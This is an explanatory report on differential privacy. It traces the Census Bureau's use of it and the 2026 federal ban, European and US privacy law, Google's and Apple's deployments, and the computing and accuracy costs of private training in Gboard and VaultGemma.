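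### The objections, and the Alabama lawsuit

The Bureau ran 2010 data through the new system and released the results so that outsiders could judge how much accuracy was lost. Demographers found large errors for small towns, tribal lands and small minority groups. A team at Harvard reported that the noise in the April 2021 test data would prevent states from equalising district populations as precisely as courts had come to expect. Some results were absurd, such as blocks with children but no adults.

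Defenders of differential privacy replied that the old figures were not exact either, because swapping had distorted them and every census misses people. The Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 count missed about 5% of Hispanic residents, an error far larger than the noise added to any sizeable city's count. Still, demographers know roughly which groups a census undercounts and can correct for that, whereas they could not correct a single village's count for noise.

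Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that federal law entitles states to real population counts and that the Census Bureau was about to send them deliberately false ones. Sixteen other states supported the suit. In June, a panel of three judges refused to block the release of the data, partly because it had not happened yet and the harm was speculative. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, recounts that Alabama later dropped the case and states drew their districts from the noisy data. No court decided whether Title 13 required so much protection, so the legal duty that led the Bureau to adopt differential privacy rested on its own reading of the law.

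### The ban of June 2026

The Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on June 4, forbids the Census Bureau to use "noise infusion" in any statistical product. The Bureau must instead prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order excludes DP at any ε. It also excludes the older methods of record swapping and synthetic data, which the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) classifies as noise. Johnson and Bowen say in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to its standards for the 1980 census.

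The Bureau and the Commerce Department defend the order on grounds of accuracy and trust, and the Bureau says that noise raised concerns about both. A coarse figure is less detailed but still accurate at its level of detail, and a mayor can explain it to a town council. The order also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which says that its new combination of aggregation and rounding lets it publish more data. The Data Foundation treats the order as partly a policy choice about acceptable risk, and elected governments have a reasonable claim to make such choices.

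Critics think the order worsens the trade-off between privacy and detail. Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe". The critics seem to be right about the trade-off. A ban can't improve it, because the Bureau was already free to use coarsening wherever that worked better. Coarsening doesn't guarantee safety either, since a reader can combine exact tables, as in the block with three residents. Abowd told NPR that redistricting data protected only by coarsening would lose so much detail that most political mapmakers would find it unusable. The best argument for the ban is that noise damages public confidence, which matters in its own right, but when NPR asked the Commerce Department for examples of indiscriminate noise, the department gave none.

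Some of the political criticism is mistaken. *Senator Banks Calls for Investigation into 2020 Census Miscounts and Data Integrity* (2025), a press release from Senator Jim Banks' office, attributed DP to the Biden administration, although the Bureau had announced it during Donald Trump's first term. Plaintiffs in a Florida lawsuit alleged that DP and another technique had together deprived the state of two seats in Congress, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). DP can't have affected the number of seats, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals.

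In August 2026 the Census Bureau indefinitely delayed new figures from the American Community Survey, its large annual survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of over 800 organisations that use census data, called this a direct result of the order. Reports of the Bureau's plans conflict. After a conference session that month, Hart (2026) wrote in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau was not discontinuing any data products. Talking Points Memo, citing attendees' notes from the same session, reported in *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* that officials had confirmed they would pull entire datasets.

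For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release a test dataset in mid-2027 and ask for public comment. A new administration could revoke the order before then or, more realistically, in 2029. By 2029, the Bureau would have little time to rebuild a system that took more than five years to build the first time.

Neither Congress nor the courts have banned the method. A bill introduced in September 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5156* (2025), would stop the Bureau from using DP six months after becoming law, but congress.wiki, a site that tracks bills, listed no progress on it three months after its introduction. The Florida judges dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint without the claims about DP, which the judges dismissed in July, and the case is now before the Supreme Court, according to Loyola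 Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. In the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, government lawyers ask the Court to uphold the dismissal. The remaining dispute is about imputation, a way of filling in missing people, so a ruling is unlikely to decide anything about DP.

### How much the law explains

Title 13 required confidentiality when the Census Bureau withheld tables, when it later swapped records, and when it then used differential privacy. It still does now that the Bureau must use coarsening. Because this duty stayed the same, it can't by itself explain why the method changed. Before 2020, the Bureau gained new evidence by attacking its own tables. The results were too serious to ignore, and the Bureau had people who knew of an alternative.

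Comparisons within the Bureau and with other countries lead to the same conclusion. Title 13 also covers the American Community Survey, but the Bureau never moved that survey to DP, and said in 2022 that the science for doing so did not yet exist. It protects most of its economic indicators by withholding figures. Agencies in other countries have similar duties but chose other methods. In England and Wales, unlawfully disclosing personal census data is a crime, but statisticians protected the 2021 census without DP, by swapping records and slightly altering counts.

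The duty still mattered, though. After the experiment, a private company could have decided that the risk was small and kept its existing methods. The Bureau believed that doing so would be illegal, and it persisted with differential privacy through years of hostility from the people who use its data. It seems to have taken on this expensive project because it had both a strict outcome duty and bad test results. The duty alone had not been enough, and the results alone might not have been.

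The 2026 order worked much more directly. It took effect at once and left the Bureau no choice of method. It also stopped a deployment at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which had researched noise infusion and "was poised to go that route". A rule about methods can evidently decide whether an organisation uses a technique, but so far the only such rule for DP is a prohibition.

### What European law requires

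The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, gives organisations a strong incentive to anonymise data well. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, the law does not apply to anonymous information. Data are anonymous if no one could identify a person by any means "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Data in which codes replace names are still personal if someone could use additional information to reverse the codes.

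If data are personal, Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, and Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. Fines for breaching either article can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under both, organisations must consider the "state of the art" and the cost of implementation. Both articles mention pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as an example, and Article 32 also mentions encryption, but neither mentions DP. Lawmakers deliberately left the choice of technique open. According to Recital 15, protection should be technologically neutral so that companies can't evade the law by switching to a technique it doesn't cover.

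This approach keeps the law from going out of date when someone finds a new attack, but it does little to help a new technique. A company can argue that DP costs too much, and the law requires regulators to consider cost. The phrase "state of the art" adds little pressure, because a regulator can't easily hold a company to a standard that hardly any of its competitors meet. The duty therefore probably becomes strong only after many companies have adopted the technique.

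If the GDPR had driven adoption, we would expect many of the adopters to be European, but none of the nine organisations in the main section of Desfontaines's list is based in the European Union. Eight are American and one is Israeli. This is not conclusive, because the list is incomplete and American companies with European users must also obey the GDPR. But Google and Apple were using DP before the GDPR took effect, so they can't have started in response to a duty already in force.

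General privacy law probably played a part in at least one deployment. In 2020 Facebook gave academics a dataset about links people had shared on its site, with noise added to satisfy DP. Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, the academics who negotiated the release, had expected it to take two months. It took twenty, and they attributed much of the delay to the company's increasingly cautious view of privacy law. The law may have made Facebook choose DP, but without the law Facebook might have released more accurate data much sooner.

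### Safe harbours and guidance

HIPAA shows how strongly a safe harbour can affect the choice of method. A hospital may treat records as de-identified if it deletes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and most details of dates, and knows of no way to identify a patient from what remains. It can instead ask a statistical expert to certify that the risk of identification is very small. DP could qualify by the second route, but the first needs only a checklist. Cummings and colleagues say that such rules have led to widespread ad hoc masking, and that advocates of DP often first have to show that masking is unsafe. They then have to persuade the hospital to accept less accurate data in return for protection that the law doesn't require.

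European regulators have been more favourable to DP, but only in guidance. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities compared several anonymisation techniques by asking whether someone could still single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something about a person. They judged that DP might avoid all three risks, while the older technique of grouping people with similar records clearly avoided only the first. They did not declare DP output anonymous.

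The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's version of the GDPR, published guidance on PETs in 2023. It recommended that organisations sharing large amounts of data, particularly sensitive data, consider using PETs over the following five years, and it described them as one way to show compliance with the duty of data protection by design. It also warned that organisations using PETs must still follow the rest of the law, such as by having a lawful reason to use the data. The regulator accepts that DP output can be anonymous if there is enough noise, but it doesn't give an ε that would always be enough. Schneider and colleagues list the office among the bodies that have been cautious about DP as a means of compliance. One concern is "privacy-washing", in which a company advertises DP but uses settings that protect almost nobody.

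### Why unclear law can deter adoption

A company has to pay for DP before it knows whether a regulator will treat the output as anonymous. Suppose the system costs €400,000 and would save the company €1 million if the output counted as anonymous. If the company's lawyers put the chance that a regulator would agree at 80%, the expected saving is €800,000 and the project is worthwhile. If they put it at 30%, the expected saving from the same system is only €300,000, and the company would do better to drop the project, even before considering a possible fine.

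The exemption for anonymous data is also all or nothing. A company that greatly reduces the risk of identification but falls just short of anonymity remains subject to the whole GDPR. The extra protection should count in its favour under Articles 25 and 32, but nobody can tell the company in advance by how much. Ordinary aggregation may protect people less well than differential privacy, but lawyers have decades of experience with it. The Canadian firms that were unsure of the rules relied on outside advisers, who are unlikely to suggest the less familiar option.

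Courts can change what counts as personal data. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling probably helps companies that share data, but some could now conclude that simple coding and a good contract are enough without differential privacy.

DP may even add a legal risk, because it attaches a number to the protection. If a company publishes ε = 8 and a privacy regulator or opposing lawyer later decides that 8 was too high, the company has published evidence against itself. A competitor that only deleted the names has no such number to defend. A regulator could remove much of this uncertainty by announcing conditions under which it would accept DP output as anonymous, including a maximum ε. It would then have to update those conditions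 as attacks improved, which regulators have done badly with HIPAA's list of identifiers.

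## Why did Google and Apple adopt it before any law required it?

Google began testing differential privacy in its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple announced it for iPhones and Macs in 2016. Both companies wanted statistics about their users but were reluctant to collect the raw data. Reputation mattered mainly because collecting raw data could damage it. Apple also got good publicity from differential privacy, but Google got very little and later retired its system after years of noisy results.

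A 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Google to run a privacy programme with outside audits, and the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012. But neither the settlement nor the proposal required DP, and the two companies' technical papers don't cite a legal duty as a reason for using it.

### Three motives that pass for reputation

A company that adopts DP "for its reputation" may fear a scandal, want to advertise its privacy, or want data that it wouldn't otherwise dare to collect. Each motive would probably lead to different behaviour. A company that fears a scandal would protect the data most likely to embarrass it, while one that wants to advertise would make sure that customers hear about the technique. One that wants more data would use DP for new collections, and lose interest if the results were poor.

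A standard example of a privacy scandal dates from August 2006, when AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, replacing their names with numbers. Within days, *New York Times* reporters traced one of the numbers to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly from her searches for local landscapers and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the data, and its chief technology officer resigned.

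Two months later, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that anyone who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could often find that person's record. Green (2016) recounts in *What is Differential Privacy?* that such a record could even reveal someone's politics. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission.

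AOL and Netflix reacted to their scandals by releasing less data, which is the easiest response and needs no new mathematics. Both scandals also came from giving data to outsiders, whereas Google and Apple used differential privacy on data that only their own staff would see. So fear of a similar scandal doesn't explain much by itself. The RAPPOR paper, which describes Google's system, cites neither case, although it thanks Narayanan for feedback.

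### What Chrome's engineers wanted to know

Malicious software often changes a browser's homepage or search engine without the user's consent. To find the main sources of these changes, Google needed to know which homepages were common across millions of copies of Chrome. But a user's homepage can identify or incriminate them. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes this as a dilemma, because collecting the settings would harm users' privacy and ignoring them would leave users exposed to the malicious software.

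RAPPOR is an elaborate version of the coin-flipping survey. For homepages, it worked like this:

1. Chrome turned the address into a row of 128 bits, almost all of them 0. Two formulas each picked a position in the row to set to 1.
2. Chrome kept each bit with probability 1/4 and otherwise replaced it with a coin flip. It stored this noisy row and reused it for as long as the homepage stayed the same.
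3. For each report, Chrome added fresh noise. It sent a 1 with probability 3/4 where the stored bit was 1, and with probability 1/2 where the stored bit was 0.
4. Google added up the reports and tested which addresses, from a list of candidates, best explained the totals.

The stored row keeps repeated reports from wearing the protection away, as fresh coins would in the survey. A snooper who gathered a browser's reports for years could at most work out the stored row, which is itself noisy. If h is the number of formulas and f is the share of bits that Chrome replaces, the lifetime limit is

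ε = 2h × ln((1 − f/2) / (f/2)) = 4 × ln(0.625 / 0.375) ≈ 2.04

A single report had an ε of about 0.53. The fresh noise in step 3 kept anyone from using the stored row as a serial number to track the browser. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that the lifetime limit weakens if a setting keeps changing in a predictable way, or if one person reports from several devices.

About 14 million people who had agreed to share usage statistics sent reports each day. Google could detect a homepage only if more than about 14,000 of them used it. Fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate addresses passed the statistical test, but those few accounted for about 85% of homepages. They included 31 that Google hadn't expected, some of which may have been legitimate. The noise did little harm for finding hijackers, since a hijacker worth pursuing will have changed many people's homepages.

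Google did little to publicize its system. It posted *Learning Statistics with Privacy, aided by the Flip of a Coin* (2014) on three company blogs, offered the code for free and asked for comments. The digital rights group Access Now later wrote that the system had arrived "to little fanfare".

### Why Google stopped using RAPPOR

Three years later, some of the same engineers reported in *Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) that dozens of Google engineers had used RAPPOR for hundreds of purposes, but had got no useful signal in "a substantial fraction of cases". Even with a billion reports, the noise could hide something that a million people had in common. By the paper's estimate, Google would need reports from a trillion people to determine clearly which of a thousand apps used which of a hundred system functions.

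Besides the noise, engineers complained that they couldn't inspect individual reports, explore the data or easily combine it with fuller data from volunteers. They also found monitoring hard to set up and the results hard to interpret. The analysts at the nine companies without DP wanted raw data for much the same reasons. Google's engineers were frustrated even though they had expert colleagues and an enormous number of users.

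Chrome's public code history shows some teams moving away from RAPPOR. *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* (Kochi, 2018) deleted the RAPPOR collection code for two web features because the team was "now using UKM instead". UKM (URL-Keyed Metrics) sends measurements with the address of the page they concern and doesn't rely on randomised response. Another Chromium change, *Log RAPPOR for the opener URL*, added RAPPOR as a stopgap until UKM was ready.

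Ilya Mironov, then a researcher at Google, dated RAPPOR from 2014 to 2019 in a set of slides. He writes in *Differential Privacy in the Industry* that it was used for more than 200 metrics and that its main challenges were accuracy and the loss of privacy over time. Khavkin and Toch date its retirement to 2021. The dates may differ because code can stay in a browser after engineers stop relying on it. These documents describe only technical problems with RAPPOR. They don't mention a scandal or a change in the law, and none gives a reason for retiring the whole system.

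Google continued to use DP in its phone keyboard and other products. Bittau and colleagues designed a successor to RAPPOR in which an intermediary strips identifying details from encrypted reports, shuffles the reports and passes on only those that enough people have in common. Each report then needs less noise, but users have to trust the intermediary. Mironov's slides mention a related Google system, then in development, and give its main challenge as "Who is doing anonymization?"

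### Apple wanted data without breaking its promises

By 2016, privacy was a central part of Apple's public image. Earlier that year, the company had refused to help the FBI unlock a terrorist's iPhone. At its developer conference in June, its software chief, Craig Federighi, showed a slide reading "No user profiling" and said that Apple didn't build user profiles. Hackett (2016), in *Here's How Apple Balances Data Analysis With Privacy*, took this as a criticism of Google and Facebook.

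The same policy was causing problems for Apple's engineers. Hackett reports that the developer Marco Arment feared Apple was losing ground in artificial intelligence. Gruber (2016), an Apple blogger, quoted a magazine profile in which a former employee explained why the company struggled to attract AI experts. "Machine learning experts, all they want is data," the employee said. The employee had since moved to a company focused on AI, so may be biased. Federighi seemed to be answering such critics when he presented DP as a way to learn from many people's devices while keeping each person's information private.

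He also showed an endorsement from Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the standard textbook on DP and called Apple "the clear privacy leader among technology companies today". This was marketing, but the privacy segment lasted only a couple of minutes and came an hour and forty minutes into the event.

The new data were the more important part. Apple confirmed to the news site Recode that it had not been collecting such data before, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's cutting-edge 'differential privacy' is opt-in* (2016). The first uses included keyboard suggestions for words and emojis, and links in the phone's search. Advertising accounts for Apple's slide about DP better than it accounts for the decision to build the system. Apple could have looked good on privacy by continuing to collect none of this data, which would have been cheaper than DP and much easier to explain.

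A year later, Apple was also using DP to find new words, popular types of health data, and websites that drained the battery or used too much memory. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes the system, which covered hundreds of millions of users. Apple found, for instance, that many people were entering *lov* and *kno*. They had accidentally hit the wrong keyboard suggestion, which added a space before the last letter.

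Apple set ε at 4 for emojis and the demanding websites. That value covers a single event, such as typing one emoji, and the privacy loss adds up with each further report. It is therefore not comparable with RAPPOR's 2.04, which limited everything a browser could ever reveal about one homepage. Apple limits the number of reports a day, and outside researchers have tried to estimate the total loss.

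### The 2025 plan for AI features

In 2025, Apple published *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, a plan to use differential privacy (DP) in more of its AI features. Apple was already using DP to find popular requests for Genmoji, the custom emojis its software generates from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". The plan added five more features, including Apple's image and writing tools.

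Emails are too long and varied for this method, so Apple designed another. Apple uses a language model to generate many synthetic emails, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices whose owners share analytics. Each device compares the summaries with a few recent emails, which never leave the device, and reports, with noise, which synthetic email comes closest. Apple learns which synthetic emails are chosen most often overall, and can generate variations on them, such as an invitation to play soccer, and repeat the process. It then uses the most frequently chosen emails to train or test features such as email summarization.

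Apple had also limited its own options here. It says it doesn't train its main AI models on users' private data, so it has few other ways to find out what their emails are like.

| Motive | Google's RAPPOR | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of scandal | Some support: the paper worries about breaches, but cites no scandal | Indirect support: a leak would have hurt a company that sells privacy |
| Marketing | Weak: blog posts aimed mostly at engineers and academics | Strong for the announcement, weaker for the decision to build |
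| Access to data | Strong: a specific security problem, and teams left when they had a better source | Strong: new data in 2016, and a similar need in 2025 |

The evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves, and wanting to improve products is a more comfortable motive to admit than fear or a desire for praise. But wanting access to data also fits what the companies did, including things they had no reason to advertise, such as a team quietly deleting RAPPOR from its code. The motives also overlap, since Apple could have collected emoji data without adding noise if it had cared less about its image.

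### Privacy washing

Accusations of privacy washing often concern weak settings. Cummings and colleagues write that many large deployments ended up with values of ε that offer "little if any meaningful privacy". But Cummings and Sarathy (2024) argue in *Centering Policy and Practice* that a company can use DP to justify collecting more data and to dismiss objections about consent and control that can't be quantified. This criticism would apply even at a small ε. In their example, a messaging app adds noise before counting which GIFs people send, but the company still decides how the protection works and how strong it is.

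This doesn't describe RAPPOR very well. Its ε was fairly small, Google published the settings and the code, and few customers ever heard of it. Apple is a better fit, since it took credit for using DP before it published any ε, and used DP to start collecting data that it had previously done without. Noisy emoji counts are much more private than raw ones but slightly less private than none at all, so whether Apple's users lost anything depends on the comparison. Apple asked for permission, which helps, but probably few of the users who gave it knew they had. 9to5Mac's *Differential privacy and data collection is still not clearly defined as opt-in* (2016) reports that anyone who agreed to send ordinary diagnostics automatically agreed to this collection as well.

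Defenders reply that even weak or partial use builds tools and skills, and there is some evidence for this. Apple's 2017 article cites RAPPOR and uses a follow-up paper on it to support Apple's choice of ε. The shuffling idea in Google's successor design grew into a research field, and Cummings and Sarathy, who are not defenders of the industry, praise it for combining high accuracy with little need for trust. By 2024, Apple's researchers had moved on from counting emoji to training models across many devices, and the company was still holding workshops on the subject in 2026.

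Early deployments seem to make later ones easier, but it is much less clear that weak settings become stronger with time. Apple published ε = 4 for two uses in 2017, and its 2025 post gives no ε. RAPPOR is also an awkward example for the defenders, because it helped others so much partly by being open and reasonably strict. It shows that a limited deployment can help others, but not that one with weak settings can.

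### Why an announcement earns more than a strong setting

Customers can see that a company has announced DP but not how much noise it adds. Apple presented an endorsement of its work on stage in June 2016 but didn't publish values of ε until 2017. Most of the audience wouldn't have understood an earlier figure anyway, since few people had heard of differential privacy, as Green noted at the time.

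A stronger privacy setting, meaning a smaller ε, immediately makes the data less accurate. In Apple's emoji system, the phone flips each bit of a report with probability 1 / (exp(ε/2) + 1), which is about 12% at ε = 4 and 38% at ε = 1. To count a rare emoji just as accurately at ε = 1, Apple would need roughly 22 times as many reports. A company that made this change would get worse keyboard suggestions and no better publicity.

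Experts are a more demanding audience. Erlingsson and colleagues presented RAPPOR at a computer security conference, where a paper on DP without an ε would have looked very odd. Within three days of Apple's announcement, Green asked the company to publish its code or at least be open about what it was deploying, and Schneier (2016), in *Apple's Differential Privacy*, applauded the attempt but wanted "more public scrutiny". Apple described its algorithms the following year, perhaps partly because of this criticism, though the timing is the only evidence for that.

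Executives mostly answer to customers and shareholders. Cummings and Sarathy think executives are unlikely to adopt differential privacy (DP) purely for safety or ethical reasons, and advise researchers to present them with its benefits, including a competitive advantage, legal compliance, and more and better data. A company can get much of the competitive advantage at almost any ε, and the data get better as ε goes up and privacy weakens.

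## What does differential privacy cost to build and run?

Differential privacy (DP) reduces accuracy, requires more computing and skilled labour, and makes organisations change how they work. Engineers have greatly reduced the extra computing since 2016, and free software has reduced some of the labour. The loss of accuracy depends mostly on how much data an organisation has. It is barely noticeable in Google's phone keyboard, but it can make a village's health statistics useless.

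### Noise matters less in large counts

The standard way to publish a count under DP is to add Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero and occasionally far from it. The probability density of the noise x is

p(x) = (ε/2) × exp(−ε|x|)

One person's data can change a count by at most 1, so it shifts the Laplace distribution of the noisy count by at most 1. This changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(ε), the limit that DP sets. The noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1.

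Suppose a health agency counts 10,000 cases of flu in a city and 12 in a village, and publishes both figures at ε = 1. The typical error is 12% of the village's count but only 0.014% of the city's, which is surely smaller than the errors doctors make in reporting cases. The noise changes a count by more than 3 about 5% of the time, so the village's published figure will usually be between 9 and 15. If cases rose from 12 to 15 the next year, nobody could be confident of the rise from the published figures, because the noise in the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of 2.

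The agency probably wants more than one table. If each patient appears in 20 tables and the agency wants a total ε of 1, each table can have an ε of only 0.05, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 28. The city's figures are still accurate to about 0.3%, but the noise is more than twice the village's count.

An organisation with more data can therefore use a smaller ε. To keep the typical error at 1%, a count must include about 141/ε people, or 141 people at ε = 1 and 1,414 at ε = 0.1. This helps explain why Google, Apple and the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy early. However, many banks and supermarkets also have millions of customers and don't appear in the public lists of deployments.

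### How to train a neural network privately

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Any of these adjustments could leave a trace of one person's data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) sets out DP-SGD, the standard method for limiting these traces.

In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples and works out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors on them. This list of changes is the gradient. DP-SGD modifies the procedure as follows:

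1. Pick a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, so that g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). If C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays the same.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to the total for each parameter. Divide by the batch size and adjust the model.
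5. Add the privacy loss from this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen limit.

Clipping ensures that no example can move the total by more than C, so a known amount of noise is enough to mask any one example's contribution. The running total of privacy loss is needed because training takes thousands of steps and each one leaks a little information. Abadi and colleagues also found a tighter way to add up these leaks. In one of their examples, with 10,000 steps, the best earlier theorem gives an ε of about 9.34. Their method gives 1.26 for the same noise, which is a much stronger guarantee with no loss of accuracy. Both figures allow a small probability, δ, of exceeding the limit.

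DP-SGD is slow because it computes a separate gradient for each example. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, which modern chips compute efficiently. In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with Opacus, a popular free library, and found that ordinary training processed 2.6 to 8 times as many examples per second. For one model, a chip that could hold 268 examples at a time in ordinary training could hold only 35 with DP-SGD.

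More efficient code can avoid most of this slowdown. Some methods work out the length of each gradient without storing it, which roughly halves the computation. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues also wrote a version in Google's JAX framework that was about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training. But the ordinary training ran in a different framework, PyTorch, so some of the improvement may be due to JAX itself. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, puts the slowdown at about 1.5 times for efficient code. The slowdown varies by task, however. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports about 6.5 times on chest X-rays, where private training also needed more passes through the data.

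DP-SGD also works best with very large batches. The noise added in step 4 is the same whether the batch contains 100 examples or 10,000, so averaging over a larger batch leaves less noise in the result. Suppose C and σ are both 1 and the model has a million parameters. A gradient of length 1, spread evenly, is 0.001 per parameter. In a batch of 100, the noise in the average is 0.01 per parameter, ten times the signal. In a batch of 10,000, it is 0.0001, a tenth of the signal. Larger batches use each example more often, which adds to the privacy loss, but over a wide range of batch sizes the reduction in noise outweighs this.

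DP also puts large models at a disadvantage, because the signal is spread over more parameters while the noise on each stays the same. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and found that, for a given amount of computing, the best model is typically at least ten times smaller with DP than without. Choosing the right combination of model size, batch size and number of steps cut the computing needed by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with their baseline settings. But extra computing sometimes brought almost no improvement unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger ε, so a company can't always solve the problem by buying more chips.

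### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is the main example of private training in production. Its language models suggest the next word and correct typing errors, and they improve when trained on what people type, which can include addresses and credit card numbers. Since 2017 Google has trained them with federated learning, which keeps the text on people's phones but doesn't stop the finished model from memorising something one person typed.

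In 2020 Google deployed a method related to DP-SGD on phones, but without a meaningful formal guarantee. DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from choosing batches at random, because an attacker can't tell whose data went into each step. Google couldn't choose phones at random, because phones take part in training only when they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi.

A new algorithm, DP-FTRL, removed the need to choose phones at random. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) explains that training depends more on the running sum of the updates than on any single update. DP-FTRL therefore adds noise to one update and subtracts the same noise from a later one, so much of it cancels out in the sum. The privacy guarantee requires limiting how often each phone takes part, and the phone can enforce this limit itself by recording when it last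 contributed.

The first model trained this way predicted the next word for Spanish speakers and had only 1.3 million parameters. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round. The privacy guarantee had an ε of 8.9 and covered everything a phone contributed, and the model worked better than the one it replaced. McMahan and Thakurta knew of no company that had previously announced a formal DP guarantee for a production neural network trained directly on users' data.

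A year later, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, reported more than twenty such models and a policy that all future Gboard language models must use DP. In five European markets, the accuracy of next-word suggestions rose by between 7.7% and 12.5%, but the new models had replaced a much older type, so the increase is weak evidence of how DP affects accuracy. Comparisons with non-private neural networks are better evidence. For English in the United States and India and for Portuguese in Brazil, the share of suggestions that users picked changed by less than 0.4% in either direction. DP therefore reduced accuracy negligibly, at least for small models with millions of users.

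Google strengthened its privacy guarantee partly by using more phones. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones per round and a noise setting of 0.54 to training with 6,500 phones and a setting of 7. The noise per phone and the quality of the model were about the same, but the second version had a much stronger guarantee because 13 times as much total noise hid each phone's contribution. A company with only 500 phones available could not have done this.

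The two Portuguese-language models show how much privacy depends on the number of phones available. Google estimated that it could draw on about 830,000 phones in Portugal and 16.6 million in Brazil. ρ, a related measure of privacy loss for which smaller is better, was 1.86 for Portugal's model and 0.45 for Brazil's, even though Brazil's model went through nearly seven times as many rounds of training.

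Better algorithms also helped. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google cut ε for Spanish in Spain from 8.9 to 5.37, and then to 3.42 by changing only how it generated the noise. By then it had more than 30 models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The lowest value required more than 12,000 phones per round and a large population, in Brazil and across Latin America.

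The newer way of generating noise used more memory and required engineers to estimate in advance how long training would last and how often phones would return. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) notes that Gboard's engineers used this method less often than an older one with worse results. So even at Google, engineers sometimes chose a more convenient method over one with better privacy and accuracy. The paper's replacement, BLT-DP-FTRL, nearly matched the better method and was much easier to run.

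*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 every Gboard production model trained on user data had a DP guarantee. In a newer system, phones upload encrypted data for training inside trusted hardware on Google's servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one English model from this system on millions of users. Training took three weeks instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget, and people typed just as well. So far the new system has trained only models with up to 10 million parameters.

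### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma tested private training on a much larger scale. It has 1 billion parameters, and when Google released it in September 2025 it was the largest open model trained from scratch with DP. Its guarantee, an ε of at most 2, covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not everything one person wrote. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a batch size of about 518,000 sequences and 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, or about 53 trillion tokens in total. That is roughly four passes through the training data.

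The table gives its scores on three standard tests, in per cent, alongside two models trained without DP.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

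In *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judge it comparable to non-private models from roughly five years earlier. This is about right, though VaultGemma did clearly worse on HellaSwag than GPT-2, which dates from 2019. DP may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older data and design.

VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong than Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the models' texts for factual accuracy, and on science topics VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Some loss of this kind follows from the guarantee itself. A private model is supposed to behave almost as if it had never seen a fact that appears in only one training sequence, whether that fact is someone's phone number or the date of an obscure battle.

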